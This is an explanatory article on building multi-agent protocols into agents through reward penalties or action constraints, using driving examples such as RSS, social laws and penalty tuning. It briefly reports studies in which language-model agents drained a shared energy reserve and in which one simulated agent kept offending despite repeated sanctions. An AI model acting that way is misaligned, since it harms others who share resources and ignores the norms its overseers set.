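# Encoding multi-agent protocols as penalties or as action constraints

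## What a multi-agent protocol is and where it can be built in

A multi-agent system is a group of decision-makers, called agents, that act in a shared environment, where the result for each depends partly on what the others do. Agents can be programs, vehicles or people, such as cars on a motorway, heating controllers on one electricity supply, or robots in a warehouse. A protocol is a rule or set of rules that agents are meant to follow when they interact, so that they do not harm or obstruct one another. Examples from driving include keeping to the right and letting merging traffic in.

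Designers have to build a protocol into agents, because writing it down does not make the agents follow it. Someone designing a self-driving car to let others merge has two main ways to build in that rule. One is to let the car break the rule but subtract a penalty from its score whenever it does. The other is an action constraint, which removes the forbidden manoeuvre from the actions the car can choose.

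### Agents, objectives and equilibrium

*Self-Learning Restriction-Based Governance of Multi-Agent Systems* (Oesterle, 2024) describes the interaction between agents as a loop. Each agent perceives the environment and chooses an action. All agents then act at once, their combined actions change the environment, and the loop repeats.

An agent's action set contains everything it can do at a given moment, such as brake, hold speed or accelerate. Its policy is how it chooses among those actions based on what it observes. Its objective is the quantity it tries to maximize, which researchers call reward when it accumulates step by step. A car's reward might combine progress along the route with comfort and distance from other vehicles. An equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. Welfare is the sum of all the agents' objectives.

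In symbols, number the agents $i = 1, \dots, N$. At step $h$ the environment is in state $s_h$. Agent $i$ makes an observation $o_i$, usually a partial view of that state, and picks an action $a_i$ from its action set $A_i(s_h)$ with probability $\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)$, where $\pi_i$ is its policy. The joint action $a_h = (a_1, \dots, a_N)$ gives each agent a reward $r_i(s_h, a_h)$ and moves the environment to its next state with probability $P(s_{h+1} \mid s_h, a_h)$. Over $H$ steps, agent $i$'s objective and the welfare of the whole group are

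$$J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h r_i(s_h, a_h)\right], \qquad W(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i(\pi).$$

Here $\pi$ stands for all the policies together, $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over chance, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Policies $\pi^*$ form an equilibrium if, for every agent $i$ and every other policy $\pi_i$ it might adopt,

$$J_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \ge J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*),$$

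where $\pi_{-i}$ means the policies of everyone except $i$. Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bears the Burden?*, use nearly this model for agents that share a cost limit, and Oesterle, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *RAISE the Bar*, use a close relative of it for road traffic.

The definition of equilibrium does not depend on $W$, so agents can settle into a stable pattern that is bad for all or most of them.

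### Four cars and a merging lane

Suppose four cars are driving in a line on a main road while another car tries to merge. Each of the four can close the gap in front of it. Closing the gap gains them 1, 3, 4 and 8 (the last may be carrying someone late for a train), and each closure harms other road users by 5 in total, because the merging car has to brake and the traffic behind it bunches up. The protocol is to leave the gap open.

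With no rule in force, every car closes, because each gains by closing whatever the others do and none bears the 5 units of harm it causes. The gains total 16 and the harm totals 20, so welfare is −4. If all four keep the rule, welfare is 0. Each car has a sensible objective, to get where it is going, but the equilibrium is worse than the outcome in which they all hold back.

The numbers hide one complication. Write $g_i$ for a car's gain and let $x_i$ be 1 if it closes and 0 if it does not. Then

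$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{4} (g_i - 5)\,x_i,$$

and the four terms are −4, −2, −1 and +3. The fourth closure is worth more than the harm it does. Welfare would peak at 3 if only that car closed, so a blanket rule against closing beats having no rule but misses the best outcome.

The welfare sum leaves out penalties. If the fourth car's owner pays a fine, the road authority gains exactly what the owner loses, so welfare changes only if somebody drives differently because of the fine. In software, the penalty is usually a number that the training program subtracts from the car's reward, and nobody receives it. Cao and colleagues therefore train their agents on the penalised reward but compute welfare from the original one. Leaving penalties out is right for fines and training penalties, but it would mislead for punishments that destroy something of value, as when an authority impounds a car for a week.

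Merging is a standard example in research on cooperative driving. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) lists merging and intersections as places where individually rational driving lowers collective welfare. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026) analyses a harder version, the weaving ramp, where an entry and an exit are so close together that joining and leaving cars must cross paths. Drivers going straight through can stay in the disturbed lane or move over, and how well either choice works for them depends on how many others make it. In the model, as centrally steered cars replace some of the self-interested human drivers, total delay stays flat over whole ranges and drops only when the share of steered cars passes certain thresholds, because the remaining humans adjust their lane choices in response.

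Language-model agents can run into a similar problem. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of a model each manage one electricity user, with all four users drawing on a shared reserve that refills over time. Each copy was told to keep its own service running and had no way to talk to the others. The GPT, Gemini and Grok models all preserved the reserve as long as demand stayed within its peak refill rate. At the higher of two scarcity levels, early requests averaged 1.21 times that rate. Within five to seven rounds, the reserve fell below the level at which it refills fastest, and the same four agents then suffered the shortages.

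The energy case differs from the merging case in one respect, though, because short-sightedness did much of the damage. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested users would have sustained the reserve if they had valued each coming round at 95% of the present one. On the main road, foresight does not help, because the car that closes the gap is never worse off for it.

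Self-interest can also produce good collective outcomes. *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits* (2025) reports that driving agents trained on a simple self-interested reward, with no system-level goal, behaved in ways that were good for mixed traffic as a whole. In the simulation of *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (2025), selfish self-driving cars raised overall traffic efficiency by about 1%. Altruistic ones lowered it, and took on 23% more delay themselves for a minor benefit to human drivers. Before imposing a protocol, a designer therefore needs some evidence that the agents' interests actually conflict and that the protocol would help.

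### Four places to intervene

Oesterle and colleagues point out that an outside designer can intervene at four places in the loop of observing and acting, each corresponding to one element of the model.

| Place | What the designer changes | At the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Observations ($o_i$) | What an agent perceives | The car receives a message that another is about to join |
| Rewards ($r_i$) | What an agent gains or loses by an action | Closing the gap costs the car points |
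| Available actions ($A_i$) | What an agent can do | The controller will not accelerate into the gap |
| The environment's response ($P$) | What follows from the joint action | Engineers lengthen the slip road, so that a closed gap does less harm |

In their view, interventions on observations and on the environment's response are rather artificial and have very limited use in real systems. That is a little strong for roads, where signs and longer slip roads are ordinary engineering. But the designer of a car's driving software cannot rebuild the road, and hiding things from the car's sensors to make it drive more considerately would be dangerous. Sending it a message about the merging car does not change its incentive to close the gap. That leaves rewards and actions, which the software designer controls directly.

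A penalty replaces the reward $r_i$ with $r_i - \lambda c_i$, where $c_i$ is 1 when agent $i$ breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. An action constraint leaves $r_i$ unchanged and replaces the action set $A_i(s)$ with a smaller one. Oesterle argues that steering agents with rewards assumes that one agent's rewards are comparable with another's and that the designer has unlimited resources to provide them. An action constraint requires neither assumption, nor any knowledge of how the agents work internally.

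Restrictions have a limit too, because a ban that helps in one game can hurt in another. Oesterle and colleagues give two small games in which two players each choose *a*, *b* or *c*. In the first, both get 2 if both choose *b*, and both get 1 if both choose *c*. If one chooses *b* and the other *c*, the player who chose *c* gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The only equilibrium is for both to choose *c*, with a total welfare of 2. Without *c*, both choose *b* and welfare doubles to 4. In the second game, both players again end up choosing *c*, but this gives a welfare of 8, and no outcome without *c* gives more than 4, so the same ban cuts welfare by at least half.

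Removing actions can steer agents away from a bad equilibrium, but it cannot raise the best attainable welfare, because it only narrows what they can do. On the main road, a ban on closing the gap moves the cars from −4 to 0 but makes 3 unattainable.

### Social laws

The idea of coordinating artificial agents by ruling out some of their actions in advance took shape in the early 1990s. The computer scientists Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz set out a general model of "social laws" for computational systems in *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1992) and a fuller one in *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995). They credited earlier work by Moses and Tennenholtz with making the underlying idea explicit.

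Their motivating case was a plan to fill a Stanford building with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No programmer could foresee every encounter between robots, and if the robots negotiated whenever two of them met, they might spend most of their time negotiating. A law set in advance that every robot keeps to the right of the path prevents head-on collisions without negotiation.

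Shoham and Tennenholtz define a constraint as a pair $(a, \varphi)$, which forbids action $a$ in every state where the condition $\varphi$ holds. A social law is a set of such pairs, with at most one per action. For the four cars, $a$ would be "close the gap" and $\varphi$ "a car is merging ahead". A good law must leave each agent enough freedom to reach its own goals while preventing it from wrecking the plans of others.

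Shoham and Tennenholtz worked through this trade-off for robots on a square grid of $n$ rows and $n$ columns. One law makes every robot follow a fixed route through the entire grid. It prevents all collisions, but a robot may need on the order of $n^2$ steps to reach a neighbouring square. Another law, for robots that can sense their immediate neighbours, lays a coarse network of one-way lanes over the grid and gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrives first. If there are few robots relative to the size of the grid, a journey that would take a lone robot $t$ steps then takes roughly $t + 2n$, again without collisions. Shoham and Tennenholtz designed these laws by hand. They also proved that the general problem of finding a useful law automatically is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every case as systems grow.

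All these guarantees depend on every programmer following the law. Tennenholtz (1998) later dropped this assumption and brought incentives into the study of permitted actions by looking for stable social laws, under which an agent has no reason to deviate.

### Regimentation and regulation

Researchers on rule-governed agents call the two approaches regimentation, which makes violations impossible, and regulation (or enforcement), which leaves violations possible and responds to them. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, in *Regulated MAS*, credit the distinction to Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot, whose chapter *On the Characterisation of Law and Computer Systems* (1993) analysed legal systems and computer systems within one framework of norms.

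In a companion chapter, *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems* (1995), Jones and Sergot used the library regulations at Imperial College as their example. They argued that a logic of obligation is necessary when one must distinguish what ought to be the case from what is the case. Regimentation removes this difference for the behaviour it covers. Noriega and colleagues remark that a norm no agent can break looks more like a law of physics than a norm.

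*The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, describes regimentation as deleting moves from a game and enforcement as making those moves irrational. Some rules cannot be regimented. A bank can program its computers so that an account never goes into overdraft, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. The paper gives another example, the rule that a borrower must return a library book within two weeks. Where the designer can choose either method, regimentation is simpler and more predictable. The argument for enforcement is that whoever writes the rule cannot foresee every circumstance, and an agent on the spot may have good reason to break it.

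*Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) gives an example with self-driving cars. A road is 10 kilometres long, the speed limit is 15 kilometres an hour, and the designer wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on it. A car that obeys the limit needs 40 minutes. If the cars are physically unable to exceed the limit, none can meet the designer's real aim until somebody rewrites the rule. If the fine for exceeding the limit is 5 euros, some will pay it and get through in time, but few would if the fine were 10,000 euros.

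Action constraints are a form of regimentation and penalties a form of regulation, but regulation covers more than penalties in an agent's objective. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), language-model agents read the norms in their prompts and can report one another, and a reported agent may be removed, after which it earns nothing. Such a sanction deters an agent only if the agent's choices respond to it. In the simulated society of *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Unlike a penalty subtracted from the reward during training, which acts directly on the agent's policy, a sanction announced to an already trained language model may not affect its behavior.

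Regimentation can fall short too. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) describes a safety system that blocks any command likely to push a room's temperature out of its permitted range. Even when the system blocks a command, the room may still overheat because of a disturbance missing from the system's model or because the building drifts afterwards. Similarly, a controller on the main road can refuse every command to accelerate into the gap, but the gap will still close if the car ahead brakes. "Do not close the gap" and "keep the gap open" are different rules, and enforcing one does not automatically secure the other.

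## Stating the rule so that a machine can check it

Both of those rules leave open how large the gap must be. A human driver can work with "keep a safe distance", but a program needs a test that takes the current state and a proposed action and returns yes or no. Without that test, the program has no basis for penalizing or blocking an action.

### A formula for the following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give such a test as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model of careful driving that they developed at the company Mobileye. They begin with the worst case on a single-lane road. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it ever will. For a short response time the car behind does not react, and it may even be speeding up. Then it brakes too, until both cars have stopped. The distance between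 them is safe if they never touch, and the smallest safe distance is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right\}.$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the response time. The rear car accelerates by at most $a$ during that time and afterwards brakes by at least $b_r$. The front car brakes by at most $b_f$. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with $\rho$ = 0.5 s, $a$ = 2 m/s², $b_r$ = 4 m/s² and $b_f$ = 8 m/s².

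| Term | Meaning | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| $v_r\rho$ | Distance the rear car covers at its present speed before it reacts | 10.0 |
| $\frac{1}{2}a\rho^2$ | Extra distance if it accelerates in that time | 0.25 |
| $(v_r + a\rho)^2 / 2b_r$ | Its braking distance from the 21 m/s it has then reached | 55.1 |
| $v_f^2 / 2b_f$ | The front car's braking distance, which counts in the rear car's favour | −25.0 |
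| $d_{\min}$ | Smallest safe distance | 40.4 |

If $b_r$ is 6 instead of 4, the third term falls to 36.75 and the safe distance to 22 metres, about half what it was. The road and the speeds are the same, and the brakes may be too, because $b_r$ is the braking that the rear car commits to, which may be less than it can manage.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove the formula only for a rear car that commits to weaker braking than it expects from the car in front. If the rear car brakes harder instead, with $b_r$ = 10 and $b_f$ = 5, the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But the rear car gains about 2.1 metres on the front car before their speeds match, so they would collide if they started any closer than that.

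RSS also prescribes how the rear car must respond to an unsafe gap. The front car can create one just by slowing down, so it would make little sense to count every short gap as the rear car's violation. Once the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car may accelerate by at most $a$ for $\rho$ seconds, and must then brake by at least $b_r$ until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped, it must not start. Written as a social law, the rule forbids the action "brake by less than $b_r$" under the condition "the gap has been unsafe for longer than $\rho$". To check it, the car needs both speeds, the gap and a clock.

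The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is by induction over time. After a safe moment, either the gap stays safe or the response brings the rear car back to a safe gap, or to a stop, without contact. The same argument then applies from the next safe moment. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalizes RSS in a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof, and proves that no collisions occur along the direction of travel. It also compiles the model into Python code in a way that ensures the proof still holds for the code.

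### Who sets the numbers

The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than $b_f$, and the rear car cannot determine how good the front car's brakes are. A cautious designer could set $b_f$ very high, but this increases the distance the rear car must keep. In the example, the distance grows from 40.4 to 45.4 metres at 10 m/s². With no upper limit it reaches 65.4 metres, because the rear car must then treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this rules out a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the values, because each value amounts to an assumption that drivers are allowed to make about one another.

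An overview by the engineering body IEEE (2022) found only two such assumptions in regulation. A German rule lets an automated lane-keeping system assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². A United Nations rule counts any braking by the system itself above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

IEEE 2846 lists the properties of other road users that a safety model must bound in each of several driving scenarios. When a car follows another vehicle, the property is how hard that vehicle can brake. For a pedestrian near a crossing, the properties include speed. The standard does not set the values, and the evidence is not enough to determine them. In the studies that IEEE reviewed, top pedestrian speeds ranged from 1.8 m/s for walking to 12.4 m/s for running, which is about as fast as any sprinter has ever run. A car that allowed for 12.4 m/s would have to drive very slowly past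 every pavement with people on it.

A companion document, IEEE 3321, offers guidance on finding and validating values (IEEE, 2024), and a 2025 amendment to the standard adds scenarios with lane changes and more types of road user. The standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction. This is a gap for a test like $d < d_{\min}$, because a car that misjudges $d$ by ten metres can pass the test and still be too close.

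### Never, rarely, or within a budget

Once a test exists, the designer still has to decide how often an agent may fail it. With $c_i = 1$ marking a violation by agent $i$, as before, the rule can take three forms:

$$\text{never:}\quad c_i(s_h, a_h) = 0 \ \text{ at every step } h$$

$$\text{with limited probability:}\quad \Pr\big[c_i(s_h, a_h) = 1 \text{ for some } h\big] \le \delta$$

$$\text{within a cost budget:}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h} c_i(s_h, a_h)\right] \le B$$

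The cost budget limits the average amount of violation but permits individual violations. When $\delta$ or $B$ is zero, all three forms are practically equivalent. Above zero, they can rank cars differently. Suppose two cars each make 1,000 trips, and the designer allows either violations on at most 1% of trips or an average of up to half a violating step per trip.

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
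| Record | One step too close on each of 40 trips | 100 steps too close on each of 8 trips |
| Never | Broken | Broken |
| At most 1% of trips | Broken (4%) | Kept (0.8%) |
| At most 0.5 steps per trip on average | Kept (0.04) | Broken (0.8) |

A limit on the probability of a violation suits harms where one violation is a disaster, while a budget suits harms that add up, such as noise or wear.

The three forms also differ in how anyone can check them. A program can test a "never" rule at each step as the car drives, but a limit on probability applies to a whole population of trips. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate for human drivers in the United States at about one fatal accident per million hours, and suggest that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer, at one per billion hours. They estimate that testing this on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and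 engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software. Even then the evidence would be weak, because a car with an accident rate of $p$ per hour has about a 37% chance of driving $1/p$ hours without an accident.

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" uses different forms for different parts of the car. The planning software must obey RSS at every step, and a proof can establish that it does. The probability target applies to the sensors, whose errors engineers can measure on recorded data. The paper estimates that about 100,000 hours of recordings would be enough, because the design combines independent sensing systems.

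### Splitting a shared rule into individual duties

A car can keep to a speed limit whatever other cars do, but it cannot guarantee "no collisions" by itself. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car surrounded by others on a motorway, which can do nothing to stop the others from hitting it. A car could only be sure of avoiding that position by staying parked. To build "no collisions" into a single car, designers must first turn this shared rule into a set of duties that each car can fulfil and check for itself.

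RSS makes this split for every pair of cars. When two cars travel in the same direction, the rear car owes the response described above and the front car must not brake harder than $b_f$. If both do their part they cannot collide, so whichever car failed in its duty is responsible for any collision. When two cars meet head-on in one lane, both must brake, but the car on the wrong side must brake harder. Suppose both approach at 20 m/s, with the same response time and acceleration as before, and the car in its proper lane brakes at 4 m/s² while the other brakes at 6 m/s². The safe distance is then about 112 metres, because the car in its proper lane needs 65 metres to stop and the other needs 47.

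Checking the rule for one pair of cars at a time takes little computation. A car works out the highest acceleration that each neighbour's presence allows and takes the lowest of the results. This works only because the designers chose the duties carefully. If a front car also had to speed up whenever somebody approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car ahead at the same time. It would then have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes far more computation and a different proof.

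### Precedence in "Rules of the Road"

Cai (2021) points out in *Safe and Interpretable Autonomous Systems Design* that RSS does not guarantee progress. If all cars stand still forever, they avoid collisions but never reach their destinations. *Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) presents a protocol with proofs of both safety and progress for a simplified city, where cars move in discrete steps on a grid of squares.

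Each car applies ten yes-or-no tests to its possible actions, arranged in tiers. The tests include whether an action would make the car hit a fixed obstacle, run a red light or move closer to its destination. The car prefers the action that passes the most tests in the highest tiers. Safety and traffic law rank above progress, so the car always prefers braking to taking a shortcut through a red light. The test for collisions with moving cars comes later in the procedure, because if it were part of the ranking, no car would ever propose a lane change.

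Among cars on the same carriageway, the protocol then gives precedence to the one further ahead, and equal precedence to cars that are level. Each car can determine this from its own surroundings, and Cai and colleagues prove that these local results never form a cycle in which every car waits for another.

Lane changes also need a rule for which car goes first. Suppose cars A and B are level in neighbouring lanes, and A sends B a request to move into B's lane. A may send this request only if B could brake hard enough to leave room. Each car counts the steps since it last made progress, and the car with the higher count has priority, with ties decided by identity number. If A has waited three steps and B one, B must brake and A may move over, after which A's count returns to zero.

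The safety proof resembles the one for RSS. Every car's backup plan is to brake as hard as possible until it stops. If all the backup plans are safe at the start, and no car ever takes an action that makes its own or another car's backup plan unsafe, then no two cars ever occupy the same square. This is a "never" rule. Progress is a different kind of property. It requires that every car eventually arrives, so no finite wait can show that a car has failed it.

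The assumptions are demanding. All vehicles are cars of one type and follow the protocol. They know the intentions and counts of the cars around them, and their messages never fail. Traffic lights govern every junction, and no carriageway has more than two lanes. The progress proof also needs light traffic. If the smallest loop of road has $M$ squares outside junctions, the number of cars $N$ in the entire network must satisfy $N < M - 1$, because cars that fill a loop can deadlock, each waiting for the one in front. If the smallest loop in a city has 40 such squares, the proof covers at most 38 cars, however large the city is.

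The bound is probably far stricter than necessary. Cai and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 250 steps on each of three maps, with more cars than the proof allows, and saw no collisions or deadlock. On average, 77% of the cars reached their destinations on a straight road, and 36% and 43% did on two city grids. These figures understate the protocol's performance because new cars kept entering, and the late ones had little time to arrive.

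### Testing what a rule leaves each agent

A guarantee that agents will eventually arrive is weak, so a designer may also want to know how much of its objective each agent keeps under a rule. Fernandez, Probine and colleagues (2026) measure this with a number, $\alpha$, in *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments*. They start from the observation that planning is much easier for an agent that ignores the others. If four cars have ten actions each, a car planning alone compares ten actions at each step, while planning for all four together means comparing 10,000 combinations.

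Let $E_i$ be what agent $i$ would earn with its best plan if the law were in force and all the other agents followed some default behaviour, usually doing nothing. The system is $\alpha$-robust if each agent still earns at least $\alpha E_i$ when all the agents carry out these plans at the same time. If $\alpha = 1$, the agents can plan as if they were alone and lose nothing.

An agent may have several equally good solo plans, and the guarantee has to hold for every combination of them. The procedure for finding $\alpha$ therefore has two stages. It first solves each agent's solo problem and records every action that is optimal in each state. It then restricts all agents to those actions and searches for the combination that is worst for agent $i$, which leaves that agent with $F_i$. The highest $\alpha$ the system supports is the smallest ratio among the agents:

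$$\alpha^* = \min_i \frac{F_i}{E_i}.$$

Fernandez and colleagues use a two-by-two grid to show why agents need a law. A blue agent starts in the north-west and earns 1 when it reaches the south-east. A red agent starts in the south-east and earns 1 when it reaches the north-west. If they land on the same square, they crash and earn nothing. Each has two equally short routes, one through the north-east corner and one through the south-west. If both pick the same corner, they meet there, so without a law neither can count on earning more than 0. If a law permits only clockwise moves, blue goes through the north-east while red goes through the south-west, and both arrive after two steps and earn 1 each.

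Computing $\alpha$ for this example requires changing where the agents start. If red does nothing while blue plans alone, red occupies blue's destination and blue earns nothing. In their experiments, Fernandez and colleagues avoid this by starting the agents outside the grid and letting them drop in, so that each plans for an empty grid. With that change, $E_i$ is 1 for both agents (ignoring any discount for delay), and $F_i/E_i$ rises from 0 without the law to 1 with it.

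Laws should be compared by the product $\alpha E_i$, because $E_i$ is what the agent could earn alone under the same law, and a strict law can raise $\alpha$ while lowering $E_i$. A speed limit of 10 miles an hour, for example, would make cars very robust to one another but limit how much each could achieve even on an empty road. If a strict law gives $\alpha$ = 1 and $E_i$ = 4, and a looser one gives $\alpha$ = 0.7 and $E_i$ = 10, the strict law guarantees 4 and the looser one 7. In the experiments, agents could move fast at the risk of slipping into a neighbouring square, or slowly without risk. A law requiring slow movement helped when two agents had to pass each other in opposite lanes and fast moves sometimes slipped. When they had to swap corners under the clockwise law, requiring slow movement helped on short grids but hurt on long ones.

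The guarantee also assumes that every agent obeys the law and follows its solo plan. An agent that could predict the others might do better by departing from its plan, so $\alpha$-robustness does not show that the agents are in equilibrium.

### Finding a law automatically

Fernandez and colleagues test laws that somebody has already proposed, but finding a law is harder. Shoham and Tennenholtz pick out certain states that agents may need to travel between, and call a law useful if an agent can always get from any one of these states to any other, whatever the other law-abiding agents do. They proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete.

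The number of candidate laws grows very quickly with the size of the grid. The two-by-two grid has eight possible moves from one square to the next, and a law can ban or permit each of them, so there are 2⁸, or 256, laws. A ten-by-ten grid has 360 moves, and the number of laws has 109 digits. A clever method might skip nearly all the candidates, but the NP-completeness result suggests that no method can do this in every case. Shoham and Tennenholtz also identify conditions that make the problem tractable, and they point out that a designer has to solve it only once, before the agents start running, so a slow computation is acceptable.

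In practice, people write the law and use machines to check it, as with RSS and "Rules of the Road". Fernandez and colleagues also hope to automate the search for a law, by considering bans only on actions that appear in the worst-case plans their test finds.

When several laws would work, *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) proposes choosing one that restricts agents as little as possible, so that they can adapt when their goals or abilities change. How many restrictions are needed depends on how the designer expects the agents to behave. The clockwise law bans four of the eight moves on the small grid. If both agents head straight for their goals, it is enough to ban two moves, south from the north-west corner and north from the south-east corner. But red could then legally turn back from the south-west corner just as blue enters the south-east corner, and they would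 crash. The clockwise law prevents that crash, even if red has no sensible reason to turn back.

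## Writing the rule as a penalty and setting its size

Once a program can tell whether an action breaks a rule, writing the penalty itself takes one line. With $r_i - \lambda c_i$ as its reward at each step, agent $i$ maximizes

$$J_i^{\lambda}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h \big(r_i(s_h, a_h) - \lambda\, c_i(s_h, a_h)\big)\right].$$

The hard part is choosing $\lambda$, the size of the penalty. In the merging example, a car closes the gap if its gain is greater than the penalty, so the effect of each penalty depends on the four gains of 1, 3, 4 and 8.

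| Penalty | Gains of the cars that still close | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 3, 4, 8 | −4 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 8 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 4, 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 |
| 9 | none | 0 |

Penalties of 2 and 9 give the same welfare, because the first is too low and the second is too high. With a penalty of 2, three cars close, and two of them do more harm than good. With a penalty of 9, no car closes, not even the fourth, whose closure would be worth 3 more than the harm it did. Welfare peaks at 3 for any penalty between 4 and 8, and the fourth car then breaks the rule every time. A designer who judged the penalty by how often the cars obey would choose 9 and lose 3 in welfare.

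### Charging for the harm done

The designer can set $\lambda$ equal to the harm that a violation does to others, which is 5 here. Economists call such a charge a Pigouvian tax. The designer does not need to know what the drivers gain, because each driver compares that gain with the charge. Suppose that the next morning the gains are 2, 6, 7 and 12. With a penalty of 5, the last three cars close, and welfare is 1 + 2 + 7 = 10, the highest possible. A penalty of 7.5, which worked just as well the day before, would prevent two closures whose gains exceed the harm and leave welfare at 7.

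The harm can depend on how many others do the same thing. Suppose $x$ cars use a road and each takes $10 + x/10$ minutes. With 100 cars, the trip takes 20 minutes, and one more car adds a tenth of a minute for each of the 100 others, or 10 minutes in total. The new driver already considers their own travel time, so the toll should equal the value of the 10 minutes added to other drivers' trips. With 50 cars, it should equal the value of 5 minutes. Transport economists call this a marginal-cost toll, and it has to change with the traffic.

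Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, propose a way to adjust such charges while the agents are still learning. At each round $k$, the operator moves agent $i$'s charge part of the way towards the harm that the agent currently does:

$$p_{i,k+1} = (1-\beta)\,p_{i,k} + \beta\, e_{i,k}.$$

Here $e_{i,k}$ is how much a small increase in the agent's action adds to everyone's combined loss, minus how much it adds to the agent's own loss, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the charge adjusts. At the merge, closing adds $5 - g_i$ to the combined loss and $-g_i$ to the car's own loss, so the difference is 5 whatever the gain $g_i$. With $\beta = 0.5$ and no initial charge, the charge rises to 2.5, then 3.75, then 4.375. The number of cars that close falls from four to three, then two, then one, when welfare reaches 3.

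The operator has to know how costs respond to behaviour, but not how the agents learn. Maheshwari and colleagues prove that if the charges and the behaviour settle, the result maximizes welfare. Their proofs assume that agents choose from a continuous range, such as a speed, and that each set of charges leads to exactly one equilibrium, so the four-car example only illustrates the arithmetic. The charge must also change more slowly than the agents adapt. Many earlier methods adjust the charge in whichever direction lowers total cost at equilibrium, but Maheshwari and colleagues give a two-road network where the assumptions behind those methods fail.

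### Making the penalty large enough to deter

To prevent all violations, a designer needs to know the largest gain from a violation rather than the harm it causes. At the merge, any penalty above 8 deters all four cars from breaking the rule. In tasks with many steps, the gain includes everything the violation makes possible later. For example, closing the gap might let a car catch a green light, and the penalty has to outweigh that benefit too. The penalty has to be larger still if the designer detects only some violations. Whether some finite penalty is always enough is a harder question.

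An agent may also give the penalty less than its full weight. Suppose all four cars count it at half, so that a car closes when $g_i > \lambda/2$. A penalty of 5 then has the effect of 2.5, so three cars close and welfare falls from 3 to 0. The designer needs a penalty between 8 and 16 to restore welfare to 3, and one above 16 to stop every car from closing. Doubling the penalty works here because all the cars discount it equally. If only the third car discounted it, no single penalty would give a welfare of 3.

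In software, this can happen simply because the penalty comes late. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 and steps of a tenth of a second, a penalty that arrives seven seconds after the action counts for only half its full value, since $0.99^{70} \approx 0.5$. The designer can avoid this by applying the penalty at the step where the violation happens.

### Letting a multiplier find the size

If the designer knows neither the harm nor the gains, an algorithm can search for the penalty. The designer sets a cost budget $B$, measures the average number of violations $C_k$ in each round of training, and updates the penalty by

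$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\{0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(C_k - B)\}.$$

The penalty rises when violations exceed the budget and falls when they are below it, and $\eta$ sets the step size. A weight adjusted this way is called a multiplier, after the Lagrange multipliers of constrained optimization. Suppose the budget is one closure per merge, $\eta$ is 0.9, and the cars adapt fully to each new penalty.

| Round | Penalty | Closures | Over budget by | Next penalty |
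|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 3 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 |

The multiplier stops at 4.5, where welfare is 3, only because a budget of one closure happened to be right. With a budget of zero, the penalty would climb through 3.6, 5.4, 6.3 and 7.2 to 8.1, where nobody closes and welfare is 0. The designer still has to choose how many violations to allow, though no longer the size of the penalty.

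With a budget of half a closure per merge, the penalty ends up alternating between 7.65 and 8.1, and the fourth car closes the gap in every other round. The average is exactly on budget. No fixed penalty could achieve this, because the fourth car closes the gap every time if the penalty is below 8 and never if it is above. The search also needs violations to learn from. The cars closed the gap seven times in the first two rounds of the table, which does no damage in a simulator but would on a road.

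### Why reward shaping cannot deter

Designers often add extra rewards to help an agent learn faster, a practice called reward shaping. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and pays the agent $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ whenever it moves from $s$ to $s'$. Nearly everything cancels when these payments are added up over a trip:

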